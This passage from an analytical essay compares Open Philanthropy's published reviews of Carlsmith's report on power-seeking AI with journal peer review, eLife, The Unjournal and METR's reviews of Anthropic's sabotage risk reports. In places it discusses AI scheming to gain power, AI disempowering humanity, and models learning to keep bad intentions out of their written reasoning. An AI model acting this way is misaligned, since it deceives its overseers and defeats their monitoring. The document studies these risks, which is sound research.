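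The British Journal of Psychiatry ran a similar trial. Its editor asked 322 reviewers to take part, and 245 agreed. *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers* reports that signed reviews were 5.5% better, but the researchers had decided beforehand that a difference under 10% wouldn't matter to an editor. Signed reviews were also more courteous and took longer to write. Of the signed reviews, 18% recommended rejection, compared with 33% of unsigned ones.

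This last result is the most worrying for signed reviews, because reviewers may go easier on a paper when its author will know who they are. The BMJ trial found a difference in the same direction, but it could be due to chance. It's hard to say what going easy on Carlsmith would mean, since his report wasn't up for acceptance. A reviewer who wanted to please him might give numbers close to his, which would make the disagreement look smaller than it was. Thorstad signed a review with an overall estimate of 0.00002%, so at least one reviewer resisted any such pressure.

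The trials also tested a different kind of signing. In 1998, signing revealed a referee's name only to the authors. Carlsmith saw the reviews by default, so anonymity mainly hid a reviewer from the public and did little for one who worried about offending the funder.

Both trials rely on a form that scores how thorough and constructive a review is. As van Rooyen and colleagues acknowledge, the form can't show whether the reviewer is right, so a review full of mistakes could score well. This problem is worse for a report made of forecasts. An editor could reasonably give Garfinkel's review top marks for explaining its reasons without knowing whether 15% was a good estimate for premise 3.

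The BMJ researchers also asked authors to score the reviews, before the authors knew whether their paper had been accepted. Authors gave an average of 3.20 to reviews that recommended publication and 2.65 to reviews that recommended rejection, while editors scored the two kinds almost equally. The finding probably applies to AI risk reports too, since there is no reason to think that people who write about AI judge hostile reviews more fairly than doctors do. Carlsmith wrote the short summaries of the reviewers' objections himself, and many readers will have read only those, so somebody else should have written them, or the reviewers could have checked them.

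### Does publication change a review?

*Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might ...* (van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans, 2010) tested the effect of possible online publication at the BMJ, where reviewers already normally signed their reports to authors. For a random selection of papers, reviewers learned after agreeing to take part that the journal might post their reports online. The analysis covered 471 papers.

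| Trial | Comparison | Quality, from 1 to 5 | Time spent | Favourable recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMJ, 1998 | Named to authors or anonymous | 3.09 v. 3.06 | About the same | 56% v. 47% for publication |
| British Journal of Psychiatry | Named to authors or anonymous | 3.35 v. 3.14 | 123 v. 99 minutes | 82% v. 67% for something other than rejection |
| BMJ, 1999–2000 | Signed and possibly online, or signed to authors only | Differed by 0.04 | 182 v. 157 minutes | 62% v. 57% for acceptance |

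Reviewers who were told that their report might appear online spent about 25 minutes longer on it, with no real difference in quality. The trial is better known for its refusals, with 568 of the 1,039 people invited (55%) saying no. This figure can't show how many reviewers publication drives away, because people refused before learning which group their paper was in and the researchers had no normal refusal rate to compare with. Nobody dropped out after hearing that their report might appear online. However, the trial tested only people who could accept the idea of publication, and they may have been more careful reviewers to begin with.

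The BMJ also gave authors and reviewers a way to report any harm that came from open review, such as a damaged working relationship, and received one report in nearly five years. Van Rooyen and colleagues suggest that general medicine has so many potential reviewers that feuds are less likely than in a small research community. AI risk researchers were a small community in 2021, and several of Carlsmith's reviewers knew him or worked at institutes that Open Philanthropy funded, so the BMJ's experience is weak evidence that open review would do little harm there.

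Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior*, studied publication on a much larger scale. Five Elsevier journals began putting referees' reports online with accepted papers, and the researchers analysed 18,525 reviews from before and during the change. The share of invited referees who agreed to review fell from 43.6% to 30.9%, but it had already been falling, and it also fell at five similar journals that didn't publish reports. After allowing for these declines, the researchers found no significant effect on referees' willingness to review, recommendations or speed. The journals that published reports weren't chosen at random, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but it covers several fields.

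Only 8.1% of referees at the five journals chose to sign their published reports. The referees decided after finishing the review, and those who signed had recommended acceptance much more often than those who didn't. Open Philanthropy also let its reviewers decide afterwards, yet ten of its twelve published reviews are signed. Perhaps philosophers and AI safety researchers who already argue in public have less to fear from signing, or perhaps people who dislike signing never agreed to review.

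Both anonymous reviewers gave totals below Carlsmith's 5%, while five of the ten who signed were above it and five below. This would fit with people being more reluctant to sign a dismissive review, but two anonymous reviewers are far too few to establish that. Self-selection also complicates research that simply compares signed with unsigned reviews. *The academic impact of Open Science*, which surveys this research, cites a finding that signed reviews at the publisher MDPI were 15% longer. Reviewers there chose whether to sign, so those with more to say may just have been more willing to be named.

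Publishing reviews has since become normal at some prominent journals. The Scientist's *Transparent Peer Review* reports that *Nature Communications* made it optional in 2016 and compulsory in 2022. Nature (2025) announced that it would include the referees' reports and the authors' responses with every published research article submitted from 16 June 2025 onwards. Referees can stay anonymous. These policies weaken the argument that good referees will refuse to review if their reports are made public, although they aren't experiments.

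*Nature* still publishes reviews only for papers it accepts. The five Elsevier journals had the same rule, as did the BMJ in its trial. A referee who thinks a paper is worthless can therefore expect the review to stay private if the editor agrees. Carlsmith's harshest reviewers couldn't expect that, because his report was already public and their reviews would appear alongside it whatever they wrote. The experiments can't show how people review when they know that even a harsh review will be published.

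### Would other reviewers have reached a different verdict?

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has twice sent some of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as programme chairs in 2014 and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 26%. Two committees accepting papers at random, at the conference's usual rate, would have disagreed on about 36%. A different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

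The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% of them, and that about half of the accepted papers would again have been different with a different committee. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used public review scores to simulate pairs of committees for ICLR, another machine-learning conference. The simulated pairs disagreed on about 20–25% of papers, with no clear trend between 2017 and 2025, even though submissions grew about 24-fold.

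A similar calculation for Carlsmith's report gives a much worse result. Five of his twelve reviewers gave totals above 5%. Suppose a journal drew panels of three from a large pool with the same proportion, *p* = 5/12. The chance that a panel's median is above 5% is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 38%,

so two panels would land on opposite sides of 5% about 47% of the time. That is almost a coin toss. The comparison is a bit unfair to the reviewers, because Open Philanthropy chose some of them for their disagreements, and two people can disagree about a probability while agreeing that a report is good. But it shows how little a funder would learn from the median of three referees on a question like this.

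Cortes and Lawrence also tried to find out where the disagreement came from. They treated each score as a sum,

score = *f* + *b* + *e*,

where *f* is the quality that all reviewers see in a paper, *b* is how generous a particular reviewer is in general, and *e* is that reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Once the chairs had corrected for generosity, then, about half of the variation in scores was personal opinion.

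We can roughly repeat this analysis for the nine reviewers who gave Carlsmith a clear number for all six premises, if we treat each premise as a paper. Differences between the premises account for about 12% of the variance, a reviewer's general tendency to give high or low numbers accounts for 29%, and disagreement about particular premises accounts for the remaining 59%. The premises may simply have fairly similar probabilities, so the 12% doesn't mean that these reviewers were less reliable than the ones at NeurIPS. Most of the disagreement isn't explained by some reviewers being more pessimistic than others, which is a good reason to publish the answers to all six questions instead of only the totals.

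Even if the reviewers had agreed, they could have been wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both chose papers by counting their references. Similarly, Carlsmith's reviewers would have looked consistent if they had all adopted his 40% on premise 3. Seven years after the 2014 conference, the chairs compared its review scores with citations and found a correlation among the rejected papers but not the accepted ones. They concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. There is no equivalent check for forecasts about 2070.

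### What can AI reviewers add?

Researchers have begun running the planted-error experiments on AI systems. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and together they caught 93. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the best systems caught about 71% of the errors planted in astrophysics papers and 81% of those in machine-learning papers. Two freely available models built for reviewing machine-learning papers caught less than 3%.

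The best systems did far better than the medical referees, who found between a quarter and a third of the errors, but the papers and errors were different. Litvak also didn't measure false positives, and a system that objects to every sentence will catch a lot of errors. Even so, an AI system seems well worth using for checks that people find tedious. These can include looking for errors like those in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), where the researchers altered a number so that it contradicted a table, or changed "performs comparably to" earlier methods into "consistently surpasses" them.

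Long conceptual reports have such inconsistencies too. An automatic check might have prompted someone to clarify whether the lowest plausible total in Carlsmith's footnote was 0.1% or 1%. It could certainly have flagged that one superforecaster gave 10% for premise 6 but 15% for the total, in time to ask them what they meant.

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a randomised trial by the organisers of ICLR 2025, in which an AI system commented on more than 20,000 reviews to make uninformative ones more useful. Only the reviewer and the conference's programme chairs saw the comments, and the reviewer could ignore them. Such a system could have pointed out to Garfinkel that he gave no reason for his 30% on premise 1. Adding one would have taken him a few minutes, and readers might have learned a good deal from it.

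AI is less obviously useful for finding what an argument leaves out. In Litvak's experiment, all seven errors that every system missed were omissions, which he had made by deleting information from a paper. The cost-benefit argument and the danger of testing, which Carlsmith's reviewers missed, were also omissions, though of a different sort. Psychology has a standard list of the details about method that a paper should contain, but no such list exists for arguments about AI risk.

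Reviewers can also have AI write their reviews. Huang cites an estimate that AI had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for four AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. All but one of the twelve reviews of Carlsmith's report came out before ChatGPT, so this was hardly a concern for him, but it would be for a funder repeating the exercise now. If three reviewers privately asked the same model for a credence on premise 3, their answers might agree closely, and the funder would mistake one opinion for three. The funder could ask reviewers to disclose any use of AI, and could separately get the model's own answer to compare with theirs.

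## How does this process compare with journal publication of the same argument?

Carlsmith shortened his report into an academic book chapter, "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI", and several philosophers have examined the same argument in scholarly papers. This allows a more direct comparison than experiments on other papers, which can only suggest how academic referees would have treated the report.

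### The published chapter

Carlsmith (2023) posted the shorter version of the report online on 22 March 2023, when Oxford University Press was already due to publish it. The book containing it, *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), came out in hardback almost two and a half years later, on 2 September 2025. The chapter is 27 pages long, while the full report is 57 pages on arXiv.

The editors call the book the first peer-reviewed collection on longtermism. The referees' reports aren't public, so readers don't know who reviewed the chapter or what changes the reviewers asked Carlsmith to make. Editors of academic collections also usually invite their contributors, which makes rejection less likely than at a journal. So the chapter is a weaker test of journal review than an article Carlsmith submitted uninvited to a philosophy journal would be.

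Carlsmith's chapter keeps the full report's argument, with the same six premises in the same order, as copied in Thorstad's 2026 paper on instrumental convergence. Premise 4 refers to systems that seek power "in high-impact ways" and omits the $1 trillion threshold that Garfinkel had complained about. Carlsmith probably didn't omit it in response to Garfinkel, because he had already used the same short wording in the full report's abstract.

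The 2023 version also keeps his raised overall credence. Its conclusion puts the risk at greater than 10%, but describes the separate steps in words.

| Step | 2021 report | Conclusion of the shorter version |
|---|---|---|
| People can build powerful AI agents | 65% | "more likely than not" |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | he "expect[s]" them |
| Alignment is difficult | 40% | "quite plausible" |
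| Deployment does great damage | 65% | "plausible" |
| Attempts to correct the problem fail | 40% | "plausible" |
| Total | 5% | greater than 10% |

People could accept all these phrases and still disagree widely about the overall probability. Probabilities of 55%, 80%, 30%, 20% and 20% multiply to about 0.5%, while 90%, 95%, 70%, 60% and 60% multiply to about 22%. Carlsmith had given numbers in 2021 to avoid this problem.

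Thorstad says he leaves such numbers out of his academic papers because he doesn't think the arguments in a paper give adequate grounds for a particular probability. He also expects that referees would make him remove one if they didn't reject the paper outright. The "greater than 10%" shows that this isn't an absolute rule. But if he is right about referees, a journal would tend to remove the part of a review that a funder most needs.

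### The reviewer who became an editor

Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) edited the book and included both supporters and critics of longtermism. In his review for Open Philanthropy, Thorstad had put the risk at 0.00002%, while Carlsmith put it at more than 10%, which is at least 500,000 times as high. Thorstad still helped to publish the chapter, and the next year he criticised its argument in his own paper.

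An editor can consistently judge that a chapter deserves discussion while believing that it's wrong. But a reader of the book wouldn't learn how strongly one of its editors had disagreed with Carlsmith. It is also unclear which editor handled the chapter, or whether Thorstad asked for any changes.

The book wasn't very independent of the people involved with the report either. Greaves had supervised Carlsmith's doctorate, and Tarsney, another of Open Philanthropy's reviewers, co-wrote two of the other chapters.

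### How a brief doubt became two papers

In his 2021 review, Thorstad asked for more of a positive argument that AI systems would seek power. He later developed this objection in two papers, and other philosophers worked on the same question.

| Date | What appeared | Months since the draft report |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | The first ten reviews, including Thorstad's | 8 |
| March 2023 | Carlsmith's shorter version, online | 23 |
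| January 2024 | A survey of the argument by three philosophers | 33 |
| November 2024 | Thorstad's working paper on power-seeking theorems | 43 |
| September 2025 | Carlsmith's chapter, in print | 53 |
| June 2026 | Thorstad's paper on instrumental convergence itself | 62 |

In the 2026 paper, Thorstad starts from a definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which moves from the claim that something helps with many goals to the claim that many agents will probably pursue it. Thorstad distinguishes three claims:

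- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would make an agent more likely to achieve its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad thinks the case for existential risk needs the third, which is much stronger. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Similarly, an AI system might not seize power even if it were certain to succeed.

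Thorstad then asks whether misalignment would make AI systems go that far. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it would have no reason to overthrow anyone. To be dangerous, a system would have to care far too little about disempowering people, or want something else so much that it would accept the harm to get it. Garfinkel made a similar point in 2021 with the example of an AI system that walks through fire exits but never hurts anyone.

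Many AI systems have learned the wrong goal. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but in places with lots of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts these examples but notes that many involve very simple systems and that none comes close to the misalignment a catastrophe would require. He also told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused for sensible moral reasons.

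The GPT-4o example is weak evidence about more capable systems. Carlsmith worries that a system could understand what people want and still pursue something else, and such a system would give the same answer. Thorstad's point about simple systems is better, though it leaves open what more complex ones will do.

### What do the power-seeking theorems prove?

Some researchers have tried to prove instrumental convergence mathematically. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who define an agent's power in a state *s* as

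Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward the agent gets in its present state, and *V*(*s*) is the total reward it would collect from then on if it always acted optimally. E is an average over the goals it might have. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves only what the agent can still influence, and the fraction keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

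Turner and colleagues prove that states with more options tend to give an agent more power, and that keeping options open tends to be optimal. "Tends to" refers to how often this holds when the same rewards are reassigned among the outcomes. In a simplified example, an agent can either shut down for good or stay on and choose between two other outcomes. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways, and staying on is best in four of them. If the agent had 99 outcomes to choose from by staying on, then staying on would be best in 99% of the assignments.

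Thorstad's first objection is that avoiding shutdown isn't the same as disempowering humanity. An agent that wants to save the whales would also prefer not to be shut down. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents would gather resources at other agents' expense, but Thorstad thinks this conjecture needs further argument.

His second objection replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has 900 states and there are 99 outcomes outside it, the best outcome is in Dreamland in about 90% of the orders. By the same reasoning, most agents should choose to count sheep forever. If they would, developers have an easy way to make them safe. But a clever agent might see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike and choose something else, in which case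 counting states is a poor way to predict what agents will do.

Thorstad also doubts that rearranging an agent's values is much of a guide to the values it will actually have. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. Helping comes first in half of the possible rankings of these options. If he could also blackmail or murder her, helping would come first in only a quarter, but having more crimes to choose from wouldn't make him any more likely to commit one.

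Garfinkel had made nearly the same point in 2021 with his toy car example, in a review that Thorstad doesn't cite. But Thorstad worked through a well-known theorem in detail and showed where the objection applies.

Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments fail to establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which doesn't show that it's false. He may also be asking for more than Carlsmith needs, since premise 4 concerns only some of the deployed systems, and a single very capable one might be enough. A funder would still have to turn his conclusion into a number. If it halved Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3 after reading the paper, the total would fall to about 2.6%. If it adopted Thorstad's own 0.1% instead, the total would be about 0.013%. Thorstad's paper could support either change, but only his 2021 review shows which is closer to his own view.

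### How other philosophers developed the argument

Dmitri Gallow asked which aims would be common among agents with very different desires. According to Thorstad, if one assumes little about an AI system's designers, only a few aims qualify: keeping options open, keeping one's current goals, and leaving less of the future to chance. Disempowering people might conflict with keeping options open, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. This result is more specific than any of the reviewers' objections.

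In their *Philosophy Compass* survey *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) point out a weakness in Gallow's work. Gallow assumes that a system's desires are a random sample of all possible desires, but developers won't choose goals at random. The survey applies the same criticism to people who argue that AI systems will seek power. Power may help with most possible goals, but the goals that matter are the ones that training produces.

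The survey also separates several aims that people often group together. For example, an AI system might avoid improving itself because it couldn't control its successor's goals. If so, self-improvement might not be a convergent aim even if gathering resources is. Bales and colleagues advise readers to treat the arguments for catastrophe as attempts to show that it is plausible, not to prove it. That is a lower standard than Thorstad's, and closer to what Carlsmith needed for a credence of 40%.

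Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* is narrower still. It argues that Bostrom's version of the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and examines two kinds of account that philosophers have proposed. Few reviewers with a twenty-question form to fill in would have spent time on that. Academic papers also let philosophers correct each other, as the survey did with Gallow. Open Philanthropy's first reviewers answered Carlsmith separately, and nobody asked Thorstad, for example, to comment on Garfinkel's toy car example.

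### Who does what in each process?

| Function | Open Philanthropy's reviews | Journal or academic press |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing reviewers | The funder, with some volunteers | An editor |
| Blocking publication | Nobody, as the draft was already public | An editor |
| Checking that the author fixes faults | Nobody | An editor, often with the referees |
| What readers see | Most reviews, credences and replies | Usually only the finished text |
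| Who knows the reviewers' names | The funder, and usually the public | Usually only the editor |
| Speed in this case | 8 months from draft to the first ten reviews | 29 months from the posted version to the printed chapter |
| Length in this case | 57 pages | 27 pages |
| Credit for the author | A report that others can cite | A refereed publication |
| Credit for reviewers | A public review, usually signed | Usually none in public |

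Journal editors who keep out bad work may also keep out criticism of it. Thorstad writes that an editor at the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* rejected his paper on power-seeking theorems because the work it criticised wasn't worth criticising. The editor called much of that work "bad philosophy of mind and futurism" and worried that publishing a criticism might make it look more legitimate. According to Thorstad, this is the most common reason leading journals reject his papers about effective altruism.

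Journal review may be a reasonable way to decide what philosophers should read, but it would be a bad way for a funder to decide what criticism to hear, because criticism is most valuable when the funder is about to spend money based on a bad argument. Rejection by a journal also wouldn't have stopped Open Philanthropy from using Carlsmith's report to choose grants.

Journals are better at making authors revise their papers. In another paper, Thorstad wrote that, under many assumptions, the value of reducing existential risk would be "far from astronomical". A referee thought this was too weak, so Thorstad wrote instead that short-term projects would be more valuable than long-term ones under many assumptions. The new sentence isn't obviously more accurate. By August 2024, Carlsmith had received all twelve reviews and those of the superforecasters, but when he revised the arXiv version that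 month, he listed only changes to links and a corrected typo.

Sometimes a different paper addresses the fault. Garfinkel asked Carlsmith to clarify "permanent disempowerment". Thorstad reports that Adam Bales, one of the survey's authors, has since distinguished three notions of disempowerment and argued that it could often fall well short of an existential catastrophe. Readers of Carlsmith's report would have to find that paper themselves.

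Anonymity gives journal referees more freedom to be harsh, although in a small field an author can often guess who they are. The rejection letter Thorstad quotes shows how bluntly people write in private. But readers know about it only because Thorstad quoted it, and the researchers whose work the editor dismissed had no chance to answer. Open Philanthropy's reviewers had less protection, and some worked for institutes it funded, but Carlsmith had to deal with their objections in public.

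Comparing speed is partly unfair to the press, because a 608-page book can't be published until its slowest contributors finish. Academic writers also choose to go slowly. Thorstad's 2026 paper, for example, mentions possible objections to several premises but sets nearly all of them aside to concentrate on instrumental convergence. A funder that wanted opinions on all six premises might have needed six such papers.

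Academics have a strong reason to write refereed papers, since jobs and promotions depend on them. A review for a funder counts for much less. But scholars were discussing Carlsmith's work before his chapter was published. Bales and colleagues cited both the report and the forthcoming chapter in January 2024, more than a year and a half before the book came out.

### Is the lack of an independent editor a serious problem?

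Open Philanthropy employed Carlsmith, chose many of his reviewers, wrote the questions and arranged publication. It also funded work on AI safety, so a finding that the risk was negligible would have been awkward for it. Nobody outside the organisation had the job of deciding whether Carlsmith had answered an objection properly. An independent editor could have told him that his reply to Garfinkel about instrumental convergence belonged in the report, or that Thorstad was right to ask for a better argument.

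Open Philanthropy's defenders can reply that publishing hostile reviews makes bias easy to spot. A funder that wanted to hide disagreement wouldn't publish a review that puts the risk at one in five million. Readers can compare each objection in the public reviews with Carlsmith's answer and decide whether he avoided it. Readers of the book chapter can't see what the referees wrote, so they have to trust the editors.

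This is a good reply to the charge that Carlsmith might have ignored or misrepresented his critics. It is a much weaker reply to concerns about the choice of reviewers, because readers can't see the opinions of people Open Philanthropy never asked, or the economist's review that Carlsmith couldn't publish. Exposing a weakness also doesn't ensure that it gets fixed. Thorstad's call for a stronger argument for instrumental convergence has been public since December 2021, and the report still lacks one.

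An independent editor might not have fixed the problem either. Thorstad had raised the objection himself and was one of the three editors when Carlsmith's argument was published academically. He still wrote in 2026 that the leading defences, including Carlsmith's, don't establish what they need to.

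## Who else pays for reviews and publishes them?

Open Philanthropy also published outside reviews of other reports, and several organisations now regularly do something similar. The Unjournal pays researchers to evaluate papers publicly. eLife, a journal of biology and medicine, publishes its referees' reports but no longer accepts or rejects papers after review. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviews AI companies' reports on the risks of their own systems.

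| | Open Philanthropy | The Unjournal | eLife | METR on Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts a review | The funder | The Unjournal | The author, by submitting a paper | Anthropic and METR, by agreement |
| Who picks the reviewers | The funder, plus some volunteers | An evaluation manager | An editor | METR picks from its own staff |
| What reviewers see | The report | The paper | The paper | The report, including secret passages, and often other internal evidence |
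| Pay | Not stated, apart from the Good Judgment contract | Yes | No | No fee from Anthropic for the late-2026 work |
| Names | Usually public | Optional | Optional | METR's name, sometimes with individual authors |
| Must the author respond? | No | No | No | No |

### Open Philanthropy's other reports

Tom Davidson, a colleague of Carlsmith's, wrote two reports in 2021 that Open Philanthropy published with reviews by academics. One was about AI timelines. In the other, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Davidson asked how likely it is that the world economy will grow by more than 30% in a year before 2100. An economy growing at a rate *g* doubles in

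ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

years. At the roughly 3% a year that Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) gives for the period since 1900, that is about 23 years. At 30% it is 2.6.

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, reviewed the growth report. He found it thought-provoking and balanced, both on the historical record and on the competing theories of growth. His published review includes a discussion with Davidson, so Jones could answer Davidson's replies, which Garfinkel and Aschenbrenner couldn't do in their reviews. Jones also brought expertise in economics, which the published reviews of Carlsmith's report lacked.

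Jones seems to have written free-form comments instead of filling in a questionnaire, which makes his views harder to compare with anyone else's. A reader had to ask Davidson whether the probabilities in an appendix assumed that civilisation wouldn't collapse. Davidson said they assumed no collapse from any cause, but still allowed for AI reshaping society in a way that unexpectedly prevented growth. Carlsmith's reviewers also had trouble working out what they were supposed to assume.

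In November 2023 Carlsmith published another long report, on "scheming", in which an AI system behaves well during training to gain power later. He put the probability of this at about 25% for goal-directed systems that are capable of it, if developers train them with ordinary methods. He or Open Philanthropy could have sent this estimate to reviewers as easily as the six in the earlier report, but there doesn't seem to be a matching set of published reviews. Neither appears to have explained why. Perhaps a second round didn't seem worth paying for after the first had changed so little of the text, but that is only a guess.

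### The Unjournal's ratings

The Unjournal mostly covers economics and social science. It doesn't publish papers itself, so its evaluations can't delay or block publication. Its specialists look for research that could affect important decisions, and an evaluation manager then commissions experts, usually two per paper. The manager has no stake in the paper, unlike Nick Beckstead, who had guided Carlsmith's investigation. This partly answers the objection that Open Philanthropy had no independent editor.

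Each evaluator writes a report much like a referee's and rates the paper on seven criteria. Each rating is a percentile from 0 to 100 with a 90% credible interval, a range the evaluator is 90% sure contains the right rating. Evaluators also say what tier of journal the paper deserves and what tier they expect it to reach. They identify the paper's main claim and assess it separately.

The Unjournal gives authors two weeks to respond before anything becomes public, according to *Guidelines for evaluators*, and evaluators can correct obvious oversights in that time. Evaluators can also question the authors anonymously through The Unjournal's staff. A step like this might have cleared up Garfinkel's missing "not" and his confusing argument about evolution before publication. Each evaluation normally gets a DOI, a permanent identifier, so reviewers get a citable publication as well as the fee.

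Evaluators choose whether to be named. In one count of 113 public sets of ratings, 65 had anonymous or generic labels, a much larger share than among Carlsmith's reviewers. One possible reason is that an economist who gives a colleague's paper a low rating may later need that colleague's goodwill.

An example with invented figures shows what the intervals are for. One evaluator puts a paper on AI and wages at the 80th percentile, with a range of 70 to 90. Another puts it at the 50th, with a range of 20 to 80. The plain average is 65. The second range is three times as wide, so a reader who weights each rating by the inverse square of its width would give the first rating nine times as much influence and get

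(9 × 80 + 1 × 50) / 10 = 77.

The reader should do this only if the first evaluator actually knows more, since otherwise the method rewards overconfidence. Even without a calculation, the ranges show that the second evaluator was largely guessing.

Open Philanthropy could have used something similar. For example, when Aschenbrenner adopted Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3, a range of 5% to 80% would have shown that he was deferring to Carlsmith. But a range around a credence needs its own definition, because the credence already expresses uncertainty about the event. The range could show where the reviewer expects the credence to be after another month of thought. Carlsmith's own range of 1% to 10% meant roughly this.

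Because The Unjournal collects ratings in a standard form, researchers can also compare human reviewers with AI. In *Just Ask the Model*, Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro the same task as the paid experts. On several criteria, the model's ratings agreed with the experts' ratings nearly as well as those agreed with each other. However, the model rated strong and weak papers too similarly. If a funder had replaced some of Carlsmith's reviewers with a model like this, it might have lost the extreme views, such as Soares's and Thorstad's, that it most wanted explained.

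### What happened to eLife

eLife changed its system in 2023. Its editors still choose which submissions to send to referees, but every paper they send out then appears online with the reviews, however critical these are. The referees also help choose standard terms for the importance of the findings and the strength of the evidence, such as "important" and "incomplete". A single decision to accept or reject would blur these two judgements. The author can revise the paper, reply to the reviews or leave everything as it is.

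Many authors revise their papers after review. In the first two years, eLife received more than 12,000 submissions and published 3,000 reviewed papers and 2,000 revisions (eLife 2025). Some papers may have been revised more than once, so the share revised may be below two thirds. The first reviewed version typically came out 95 days after submission, compared with eight months between Carlsmith's draft and its first ten reviews.

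The change led to eLife losing its impact factor. An impact factor measures how often other papers cite a journal's articles, and many universities and funders use it to judge researchers. Clarivate, the company behind the citation index Web of Science, adopted a policy of giving no impact factor to journals that publish papers their referees haven't endorsed, as The Publication Plan's *eLife's peer review approach leads to loss of impact factor* (2025) explains. eLife kept its new system and accepted partial indexing. More than 100 institutions have declared their support for the model, according to The Publication Plan's *Over 100 institutions back eLife's reviewed preprint model* (2025).

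Authors were less loyal to eLife than the institutions were. *Scientific Publishing*, an eLife editorial from March 2026, reports that the journal reviewed and published an average of 84 articles a month in 2025, down from 143 in 2024, even though it reviewed a larger share of submissions (about 35%, up from 27%). Dividing the monthly averages by these shares gives a rough estimate of 240 submissions a month, down from 530, which suggests that submissions fell by more than half. Rodgers and Pattinson, who work for eLife, date the decline to the end of 2024, after the announcement about Web of Science, and report that submissions were fairly stable through 2025.

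The public reviews probably didn't cause this, since *Nature* also publishes its referees' reports and has kept its impact factor. The difference is that *Nature* still rejects papers after review. Researchers evidently value a journal's approval, or at least the career benefits that come with it.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Everyone who reviewed Carlsmith's report had the same text as the public. But much of the evidence for an AI company's risk report concerns unreleased models, training methods and security. Readers can't check that evidence, so an outside reviewer has to see material the public can't.

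Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began publishing reports of this kind in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of its models contributing to a catastrophe by acting against the company's wishes was very low but not negligible. Holden Karnofsky, who had previously led Open Philanthropy, was one of the four authors. Anthropic published two reviews with the report, one by its own staff and one by METR.

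METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how, in August, Anthropic gave a small METR team the full draft, including the passages it planned to remove from the public version, and asked METR to comment publicly on the argument and the removals. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were good, whether secrecy was worth the loss to the public, and whether any removal affected METR's own disagreements. It found the removals small and reasonable.

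METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. It then asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, so it could catch any misrepresentation. It had interviewed only one when it published, and that employee's answers were broadly consistent with the company's.

The questions revealed at least one error. Anthropic had first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of what it writes. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Carlsmith's reviewers could not have found an error like this, because he had no private evidence for them to ask about.

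#### Did Anthropic change its reports?

METR's first version of the pilot review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. Anthropic dealt with many of these, so the final version lists 9 minor and 3 significant issues, some of them new. METR still thought the model might be able to hide bad aims more easily than the report suggested, but agreed that the overall risk was low.

METR published two reviews of the next report, on Claude Opus 4.6. One covers the draft it received on 11 February 2026, and the other covers the revision it received on 3 March. The later review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), lists every issue METR dropped after the revision: two significant ones, six minor ones, and one that private correspondence had already settled. METR (2026) recommends the earlier review to readers because it shows what METR thought of the February draft. Readers of Carlsmith's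 report have to compare the versions themselves to see whether an objection had any effect.

METR withdrew or downgraded several objections after Anthropic gave it information that isn't in the report, so the public can't examine the reasons. In one case, Anthropic admitted to methodological problems in one of its experiments. The problems suggested that the model was less capable of covert misbehaviour than reported, but they also made METR slightly more inclined to expect mistakes elsewhere.

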